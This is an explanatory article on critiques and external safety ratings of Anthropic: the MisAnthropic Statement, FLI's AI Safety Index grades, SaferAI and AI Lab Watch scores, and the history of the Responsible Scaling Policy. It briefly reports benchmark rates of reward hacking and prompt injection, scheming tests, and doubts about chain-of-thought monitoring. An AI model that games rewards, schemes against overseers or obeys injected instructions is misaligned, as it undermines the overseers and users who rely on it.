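# Outside critiques of Anthropic, the AI company rated safest by most external assessments

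## The claim under dispute and who disputes it

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude models and presents itself as unusually careful about the dangers of its own technology. Outside raters tend to agree that it takes more care than its rivals. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine AI companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a recurring report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology. They ranked Anthropic first, with a grade of C+.

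"Safe" can mean safer than other AI companies or safe enough for what the company is building, so a company can rank first with a C+. Critics of Anthropic mostly dispute that it is safe enough, and they object when being safer than its competitors seems to be treated as the same thing. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, a group of academics, technologists and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence text that says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories, at least 80 according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), did not name a safer company.

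### Origins and stated purpose

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president for research, and Time reported in May 2024 that he wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which commits that company to developing powerful AI safely. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* attributes his departure to disagreements over OpenAI's direction and its approach to safety. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) adds that the founders disagreed with how OpenAI released and commercialized its models. Critics now make similar criticisms of Anthropic, which went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

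Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's full name as "Anthropic, PBC". The letters stand for public benefit corporation, a Delaware company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by its actions. Anthropic's purpose is to ensure that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish". In practice, this form of company makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors over decisions such as delaying a profitable model because it seems dangerous.

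Anthropic's structure gives its board legal cover to pursue the mission, but Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told Time that he knew of no way for the public to sue the board for neglecting it. He described the structure as "a flexibility, not a mandate". In 2023 the founders added a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. How far the trust can act against the founders is a separate dispute, because, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported from the filing, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

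Anthropic is also a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, so it has to explain why it builds the powerful AI it warns about. Amodei calls his explanation the "race to the top". He argues that a company that shows how to build the technology responsibly pushes the whole industry to meet a higher standard, and that this pressure works far better when the company is at the frontier. He restated the argument in October 2026 in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had published a list of complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

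The argument holds only if rivals follow the example and Anthropic's presence improves the race more than it speeds it up. Israel conceded part of this difficulty in 2024. He said that a company earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, while its safety researchers grow more confident the longer they can test a model before release. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension".

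### Absolute and relative standards

A company can be judged against what other developers do (a relative standard) or against requirements set by the size of the risk (an absolute standard), which every company may fail. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's index used absolute standards to grade companies, and the ranking comes from comparing those grades.

Much of the absolute criticism concerns operational adequacy, or whether a project's security, governance, safety work and ability to stop are good enough given the danger of what it builds. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on keeping advanced AI under control since before the current AI boom.

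*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the fullest account of such a bar. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, drafted it in 2017, and in the comments his colleague Rob Bensinger quoted MIRI's one-sentence definition from that year. Under that definition, an adequate project has strong operational security, keeps dangerous research closed, has trustworthy people in command, is committed to the common good, and thinks about failure the way a good security engineer does. It also has the resources it needs, a large enough lead over competitors to spend substantial time on safety, and a heavy emphasis on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. MIRI said in 2017 that it did not believe any existing project met all of these conditions.

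People who argue about Anthropic often talk past each other because they judge it by different standards. Anthropic could take more care than OpenAI and still not take enough. Even if it falls short of an absolute standard, it does not follow that the world would be better off if it closed, and the argument from relative adequacy addresses that question. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers Anthropic possibly the best of the available companies but still "insufficient to meet the moment".

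### What the critics object to

Rating panels object that companies do less than the risk calls for. The seven reviewers for the 2026 index include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Robert Trager, who studies the international governance of AI at Oxford. They want Anthropic to reform and have given it recommendations specific enough to act on. Most of them probably share the company's view of the danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists have significant concerns of their own about advanced AI. The C+ is therefore most persuasive to readers who already think the danger is large.

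The panel also has some overlap with the campaigners. Krueger signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and president of the institute that publishes the index. Anthropic still came first, so it is hard to argue that hostility to the company drove the ranking. It is less clear whether a panel with other views would have given the company a higher grade.

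**AI-safety writers**, many of whom wanted Anthropic to succeed, complain that the company broke its word. Their main evidence is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, first published in September 2023. It contained a promise to pause training or deployment if the required safeguards were not ready, which Anthropic removed in February 2026. Calvin included the change in his list of nine complaints, along with the company's enormous purchases of computing power and a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would have overridden parts of state AI law.

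These writers differ in tone. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, which circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI risk publish, describes the company's governance as weak and open to investor influence. It also accuses a co-founder of lying about the terms of Anthropic's severance agreements, based on the accounts of former employees. Mowshowitz is gentler and credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company told prospective investors much less about the danger than it tells everyone else. The writers accept Anthropic's description of the risk and want the company to act accordingly.

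**Legal scholars** ask who could hold the company to its purpose once that purpose became expensive. Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard and Katharina Pistor of Columbia signed the November statement, as did Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics. Their signatures do not show which of the statement's charges persuaded each of them. The legal question does not depend on any view about AI, since it would arise for any company that promised to pursue a public purpose alongside profit and then sold shares. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the stock market listing as a test of that promise.

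Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had made the general case two years earlier. As members of OpenAI's board, both had voted in 2023 to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. They concluded that self-regulation by AI companies "will end up unenforceable" without outside oversight, especially under the pressure of very large profits. They criticized the industry as a whole but praised the sincere efforts within it.

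**Campaigners** who otherwise disagree are united by objections to the AI race or to the concentration of power. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Its signers include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, two groups that want to halt or restrain the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public while boasting to prospective investors that self-improvement is their competitive advantage.

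These campaigners share nearly all of Anthropic's stated fears. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without people involved, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The campaigners disagree with Anthropic over whether a company that believes this should be pushing toward the technology at all.

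Other signatories want AI to move faster. Exame singled out Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, as a leading voice of accelerationism, the movement for rapid AI development. He and PauseAI can both endorse the statement's last line, which urges readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". Some signatories have commercial interests in the field. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

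The breadth of this coalition makes the statement difficult to dismiss as the work of one faction, but it also limits what the signatories can jointly ask for. They do not say whether Anthropic should stop, slow down, publish its models or change its owners, and they would probably disagree with one another. Nor did they test any of the company's models. It is also somewhat unclear who organized the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the center as having "joined" the coalition, while Mint credits the center with publishing the text, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the center.

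**Critics focused on present-day harm** reject Anthropic's priorities more thoroughly than anyone above. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes since its first safety policy, at the expense of harm that current systems can already cause, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, restoring the pause commitment would fix little because the policy addressed the wrong risks from the start.

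Few **former staff** have spoken publicly. The most prominent is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". One resignation is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff think, but Evan Hubinger, who still leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in response that Coxon was right about what people at the company believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* (Davis).

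### Who defends the company

Hubinger also defends Anthropic, writing in the same post that he believes it "is trying its best". He shares a fairly common view among the company's supporters that the danger is real, nobody has solved it, and Anthropic is making a more serious attempt than others.

Anthropic defends itself by pointing to the sacrifices it has made for caution. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that several of the listed episodes were mistakes, and that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism basically every day. He then listed his own examples of the company's caution, including support for state AI laws when they were unpopular, strict biological safeguards that annoy paying scientists, and a delay of several months before the general release of a powerful model. Amodei chose these examples to defend his own company, so they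 are not independent evidence. Mowshowitz accepts that they involved substantial sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to act as it did.

Anthropic answers that it should not have to pace its releases alone. After Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to jointly pace the release of powerful models.

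The company also has unpaid defenders, many of whom post on the same forums as the safety writers. They tend to concede that Anthropic falls short of an absolute standard. Unlike the critics, though, they doubt that one company's withdrawal would slow the field much, and they expect that a less careful developer would take Anthropic's place.

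## How outside raters score Anthropic, and why the leader gets a C+

The Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* is the newest, and the fourth since the series began in 2024. It covers 37 indicators, each a single practice or result, such as whether independent experts could test a model before its release or how well a company's policy protects whistleblowers.

### From evidence to grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public material up to June 3, 2026, including the technical reports companies release with their models, policy documents, benchmark results and press coverage. On April 20 they also emailed a 35-question survey on matters companies seldom disclose, such as their financial ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

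The staff sorted the evidence into six domains and gave it to the seven reviewers, who graded the domains that matched their expertise. They graded against absolute standards and weighed the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

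Anthropic has come first in every edition. It got a C in 2024, when the panel graded only six companies, and has had a C+ ever since. Voronoi's *Anthropic Scores Best in AI Safety Report*, which charts an earlier C+, credits the lead to Anthropic's alignment research, its legal structure, its policy of not training on user data, and the only biological-risk trials with human participants. The Future of Life Institute gave it 2.67 points in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026, although its grades in individual domains changed quite a lot.

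| Domain (indicators in 2026) | What it covers | Anthropic, Dec. 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | Tests of the flagship model for dangerous abilities | B | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms (9) | Benchmark results, safeguards, incidents, military use | C+ | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks (4) | Written policies on catastrophic risk | C+ | B- | C+ | C |
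| Existential safety (4) | Plans and research for AI that matches or exceeds people | D | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability (4) | Legal structure, whistleblowing | B- | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing (10) | Disclosure, incident reporting, lobbying | A- | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Some of this movement may come from changes to the index. The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on major incidents and one on military use, and Robert Trager joined the panel. The other 35 indicators stayed the same.

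### What the reviewers praised and criticized

Anthropic's largest fall was in risk assessment, the one domain where it no longer leads. The top three companies share a C+, but the Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI ahead because it tests for a wider range of dangers and works with more varied outside testers. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests of whether its models can carry out AI research on their own, and of scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. Another complained of "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

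The reviewers' evidence sheets describe how Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, its flagship model at the time, could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get dangerous help from the model, and ran several automated tests. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the lower of its two thresholds, which concerns known weapons, and applied stronger protections anyway. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

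When it assessed AI research, Anthropic relied partly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment of whether a model could replace a senior scientist. This officer, the executive in charge of the company's catastrophic-risk policy, drew on conversations with employees and on how research at the company was going. Outsiders cannot replicate that judgment, though Anthropic also published a numerical check of whether AI progress had doubled in speed. OpenAI, by comparison, set numerical thresholds in advance for some of its biology tests and compared its model's answers with those of scientists with doctorates.

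An earlier Anthropic assessment shows why reviewers keep asking for audits. In February 2026 the company published a Risk Report, its recurring public assessment of the dangers of its models. Citing a survey of its own staff, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, found that one respondent had never directly said the model was unlikely to become a substitute for such a researcher within three months. METR wrote its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the report. The error is small, but it affected the evidence for an important claim, and an outsider had to point it out.

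METR's review covered a single section of one report. The panel wants broader reviews, in which independent experts check the company's tests or run their own, and it found that almost no company arranges this. When outsiders test a model, the developer often pays them or limits what it discloses about their freedom to publish. This may soon change. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. How much that helps will depend on who the auditors are and what they may see.

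The reviewers also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which gives much better evidence than testing the model alone. Anthropic had earned credit for such trials in the past. The lack of new ones is probably one reason its grade fell, though the institute does not break down the change.

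One reviewer raised a more basic objection, that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they chose which risks to test for. The panel connected this to safety-washing, which means presenting a product as safe because of differences that don't reduce the largest risks. A company that tests thoroughly for a few risks and never examines the rest can honestly report that it tests more than its competitors and still miss the risk that ends up causing harm.

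Anthropic got a B- in current harms, well ahead of the other two leaders, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reviewers liked its results on safety benchmarks and its firm limits on domestic surveillance, but criticized its military work. They marked those two companies down partly over lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides and self-harm. But reviewers likened passing the benchmarks to "basic functionality", and one said that the domain does not fully represent current harm. The institute accepts this and treats benchmark results as a minimum.

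Anthropic also got the best grade for its safety framework, a B- for the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The panel judged it the most detailed of the five frameworks it reviewed, with defined thresholds, tiers of risk and accounts of how harm might occur. The RSP names an officer responsible for the policy and provides for outsiders to check compliance and review the Risk Reports. The grade was no higher mainly because the thresholds are qualitative, so it is unclear what evidence would oblige the company to act. The panel also thought that Anthropic had damaged safety frameworks generally by dropping its pause commitment.

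Even so, the grade in this domain rose from C+ to B- in the first edition after Anthropic dropped that commitment. The new policy has more detail and more outside review, and some reviewers may have thought this outweighed the loss. Longer documents may also simply score better, which would be a weakness in the method.

Every company does badly on existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first with a D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six fail. The panel found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. Some reviewers also objected to Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. One called the company's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

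Part of the disagreement is technical. Anthropic puts a lot of effort into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One reviewer argued that this cannot be the main line of defense, because "detection is not prevention". Researchers might find a harmful tendency in a model but be unable to remove it reliably, and interpretability tells them little about the setting in which people use the model. A reviewer also doubted whether alignment should be the primary strategy. On this view, the largest harms so far include suicides and cyberattacks in which models went along with their users too readily, and a model that is better at doing what people want could make these harms worse.

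Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, drew similar doubts because that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers still dispute these positions, and most of the field's current research would fail if judged by them. The institute doesn't say how many of the seven reviewers share them. But a reader could reject all three and still agree that Anthropic has not published a credible plan for controlling AI that outperforms people, which is enough to explain a poor grade.

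Anthropic did better on governance, where reviewers gave it a B. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Reviewers praised both policies for offering several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones, and for covering violations of the company's own safety framework. But even the best companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and on checks that the system works. Anthropic probably leads OpenAI partly because of its record. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated dissenters in ways that did not match their policies, but they made no such finding about Anthropic.

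Anthropic's best grade is a B+ for information sharing. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic publishes both a specification of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. OpenAI publishes a specification but not its system prompts. Reviewers also rated Anthropic's dealings with lawmakers as generally positive and described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to safety regulation.

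### The arithmetic of a C+

The institute uses the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. In the order of the table, Anthropic's grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, but the published score is 2.66.

The two numbers differ because the institute averages the exact domain scores, while the table shows only letters. The institute also appears to round down when it assigns a letter. xAI's overall score of 0.65 became an F, even though a D- starts at 0.7, and OpenAI's 2.28 became a C, 0.02 short of a C+. A domain score of 2.6 would likewise appear as a C+ and count as only 2.3 in an average of the letters, so that average will tend to be too low.

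Anthropic also gets a C+ because the institute rounds down. A B- starts at 2.7, which the company missed by 0.04 points, so rounding to the nearest letter would have given it a B-. OpenAI's apparent fall from C+ to C came from a drop from 2.31 to 2.28 (one passage of the Future of Life Institute's report still calls it a C+). The scores are more informative than the letter grades. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points and is 1.34 points short of an A, so it is about three and a half times as far from the top grade as it is from its closest competitor.

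The D+ for existential safety accounts for only part of Anthropic's low overall grade. The company's other five grades average 2.80, which is a B-. Even if the panel had given it an A for existential safety, its six grades would average exactly 3.00, a B.

The rest of the shortfall comes from the other five domains, which drew similar complaints. Anthropic mostly decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, few of the thresholds are numerical, and outsiders see only part of the evidence. The whistleblower policy gives employees ways to report a problem but little assurance about the investigation. The panel's advice includes restoring the pause commitment, replacing qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and working as hard on preventing harm as on detecting it. Of these, only prevention clearly depends on unfinished research.

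### What other raters find

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in risk management, grades only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method and applies it to twelve companies. The method has 65 criteria, based on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework never mentions it, to 100%, if the framework meets it to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

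Anthropic came first with 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI. It had the highest scores for risk treatment (41%), which covers the safeguards a company promises to use, and for risk governance (49%), which covers who decides and who checks. OpenAI scored higher on the other two dimensions, with 32% against Anthropic's 26% for identifying risks, and 28% against 21% for analyzing them, which includes setting a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to document a position similar to an executive risk officer.

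SaferAI's benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied its competitors' best existing practice on each criterion. Anthropic could therefore raise its score by half without inventing anything. This weakens the excuse that absolute standards are impossible to meet, at least for written commitments.

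The 34% score applies to version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, and not to the version without the pause commitment. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. It had judged the industry similarly in earlier rounds. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* presented SaferAI's first rating system, which ran from 0 to 5, and found that every company scored far below 4, the level that would count as strong. In the July 2025 round, SaferAI found that even companies known for promoting safety, such as Anthropic, were far from strong risk management, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored lower in that round than in the first, but SaferAI had meanwhile stopped counting research papers and model documentation, so the drop is poor evidence that the company had become less careful.

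AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covered companies' practices as well as their policies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, and no other company more than 5%. Stein-Perlman weighted seven categories by how much he thought they mattered. Anthropic's category scores are less flattering than its rank. It scored 68% for supporting safety research and 44% for risk assessment, and more than three-quarters of its total came from these two categories.

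Anthropic scored 3% on preventing a scheming model from doing harm and 3% on preparing to protect its models from the most capable thieves. Together, these two categories carry a third of the weight. Google DeepMind scored higher on both, with 8% and 5%, and on planning for more powerful AI, with 26% to Anthropic's 14%. Google's scores were still very low.

Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025, along with AI Safety Claims, a companion site where he examined companies' safety claims. Those updates predate the new RSP and several generations of models. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute cites its October 2023 and May 2024 editions, which are older still and can't show who is most open today.

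The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and Stein-Perlman all rank Anthropic first, but they did not reach that result independently. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI. For existential safety, it used the record of published research from Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch and added newer papers. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, so the agreement is still evidence of Anthropic's lead, though weaker evidence than three separate investigations would provide.

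The raters agree less about lower-ranked companies. SaferAI placed Meta above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. On AI Lab Watch, Google had four times Meta's score. A company with a substantial research program can score below one with a better policy document when a rater counts only written promises.

### Whether the scores reward paperwork

Anthropic usually comes first in large part because it publishes more. Outsiders cannot sit in on its meetings or inspect its computers, so they grade documents, and Anthropic gives them a long policy, detailed test reports, system prompts and answers to surveys. A company that says little gets a low grade whether its practices are bad or merely hidden, and the institute concedes that it often cannot tell which. Stelling and colleagues likewise concede that SaferAI's scores may underrate a careful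 company with thin documentation and overrate one that writes good policies and ignores them.

Leaving out information sharing, the domain that rewards disclosure most directly, would lower Anthropic's grade but barely change its lead over OpenAI. Across the other five domains, Anthropic's letter grades average 2.40 and OpenAI's average 1.98, a lead of 0.42, compared with 0.45 across all six. A critic could still argue that Anthropic is mainly good at paperwork, because published documents affect the other domains too, especially risk assessment and safety frameworks.

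Tests of how models behave are better evidence, since a company can't improve the results by writing a policy document. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarizes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

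Google did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers compromised its two Gemini 4 models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models came close behind. Anthropic is therefore near the top in both of these outside tests of behavior but leads neither. These results fit a company that takes real care with its models, and they suggest that its reputation is based on more than paperwork. They give less support to the idea that Anthropic is far ahead of its competitors. The two benchmarks also don't measure how well the company would handle a far more capable model, which is what most of its critics worry about.

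Disclosure also has some value of its own. METR could find the flaw in the staff survey only because Anthropic had published its argument and let outsiders review it. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, although its framework had promised to share test results. But publishing a lot doesn't guarantee good marks. Anthropic had plenty of public material about its plans in 2025, and Stein-Perlman still gave it 3% for two of the problems he considered most important.

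The objection is strongest where a document describes a process and nobody checks whether it works. SaferAI's criteria give a company credit for promising third-party audits even if it picks weak auditors, and for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The institute's panel raises the same concern, because it gave Anthropic's framework a higher grade after the company gave up its firmest commitment. Paperwork probably explains much of the gap between Anthropic and companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish no framework. It explains less of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which also publishes a framework and long test reports.

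### How far to trust the index

The index's most serious weakness is that its staff cannot verify what companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation. The index also leaves out some very important factors because companies rarely disclose them. For example, the panel does not grade how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, and the institute thinks its approach may undervalue safety culture. Undervaluing safety culture could lower Anthropic's grade, since even critics such as Mowshowitz say the company's is relatively strong.

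The grade also excludes anything that happened after June 3, 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced the model the panel examined. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. Tests like Gray Swan's are more useful to a business that wants to know whether Claude will leak its data.

Reviewers' discretion adds some noise to the scores. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one of them was unusually harsh. If five people graded a domain and one of them raised Anthropic's grade by a full letter, the domain score would rise by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03. Two such changes would have given Anthropic a B-. Erasing Anthropic's lead would take eleven or twelve such changes in OpenAI's favor, so its first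 place is much more secure than its exact grade.

The institute that publishes the grades also campaigns on AI risk. A panel does the grading, but the institute selects the panelists, the indicators and the evidence. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing closely involve the institute's own interests. They measure whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could have respectable reasons for not signing, but the effect on its overall grade is probably small because the domain has ten indicators.

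The institute's largest editorial choice is to make existential safety a sixth of the grade. It notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover the subject, and readers who find talk of human extinction far-fetched may want to ignore that domain. Without it, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in average letter grade would widen from 0.45 to 0.54.

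## What the Responsible Scaling Policy required, and what its revisions changed

The pause commitment that the index's panel wants restored was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023 to February 2026. When Anthropic wrote the first version, its models were essentially chat interfaces, and it could only guess which dangerous abilities later models would gain. It therefore promised that if a model had a certain dangerous ability, the company would put certain protections in place before going further.

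Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Their comparison of the old and new policies appeared on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization that publishes such posts as their writers' own views.

### The original rule

Anthropic tested its models against capability thresholds, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. A model that reached a threshold needed the matching AI Safety Level (ASL), a tier of safeguards. ASL-2 was the basic tier, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If it couldn't provide the required safeguards in time, it would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not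 to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

From 2024 on, if Anthropic trained a model that might help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, it had to make a case that the model was well short of the threshold for ASL-3. If it could not, the model had to meet both ASL-3 standards. The deployment standard dealt with misuse by customers, mainly through classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. The security standard dealt with theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

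If the classifiers work but too many employees still have standing access to the weights, Anthropic would meet the deployment standard and fail the security standard. Good classifiers don't make up for weak security, because a thief with the weights can run the model without the classifiers. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers such cases under the heading "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The company would hold the model back and stop training more powerful ones until its security met the standard.

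The promise always had an exception. In the first version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle.

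### Nine versions

Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy by July 2026. The table is based mainly on the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in mid-November.

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Sept. 19, 2023) | Capability thresholds, ASLs, pause commitment | First version |
| 2.0 (Oct. 15, 2024) | Threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards; more internal checks | Automatic safeguards at the autonomy threshold; fixed tests and safety margin; three-month testing interval; some ASL-2 security requirements |
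| 2.1 (Mar. 31, 2025) | Threshold for helping state weapons programs; separate lower and higher thresholds for AI research | Promise to define tests for the next ASL in advance |
| 2.2 (May 14, 2025) | Nothing | Protection against sophisticated insiders under ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 (Feb. 24, 2026) | Frontier Safety Roadmap; Risk Reports; outside review in some cases; commitments that depend on competitors | Pause commitment; stronger future security as a company commitment; lower AI-research threshold; radiological and nuclear risks |
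| 3.1 (Apr. 2, 2026) | Explicit statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Doubled researcher productivity as a possible reading of the AI-research threshold |
| 3.2 (Apr. 29, 2026) | Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Nothing |
| 3.3 (May 26, 2026) | Revised rules for updates on individual models | Old threshold for novel weapons, in favor of a higher one |
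| 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | Duty to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report | Access to unredacted reports for all regular staff (now at least 200 people); narrower AI-research threshold; reports may be up to 30 days out of date |

Anthropic released version 2.0 after reviewing the policy's first year and finding that it had not fully followed its own rules. Its policy page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists the lapses. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late and had changed the tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set was not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

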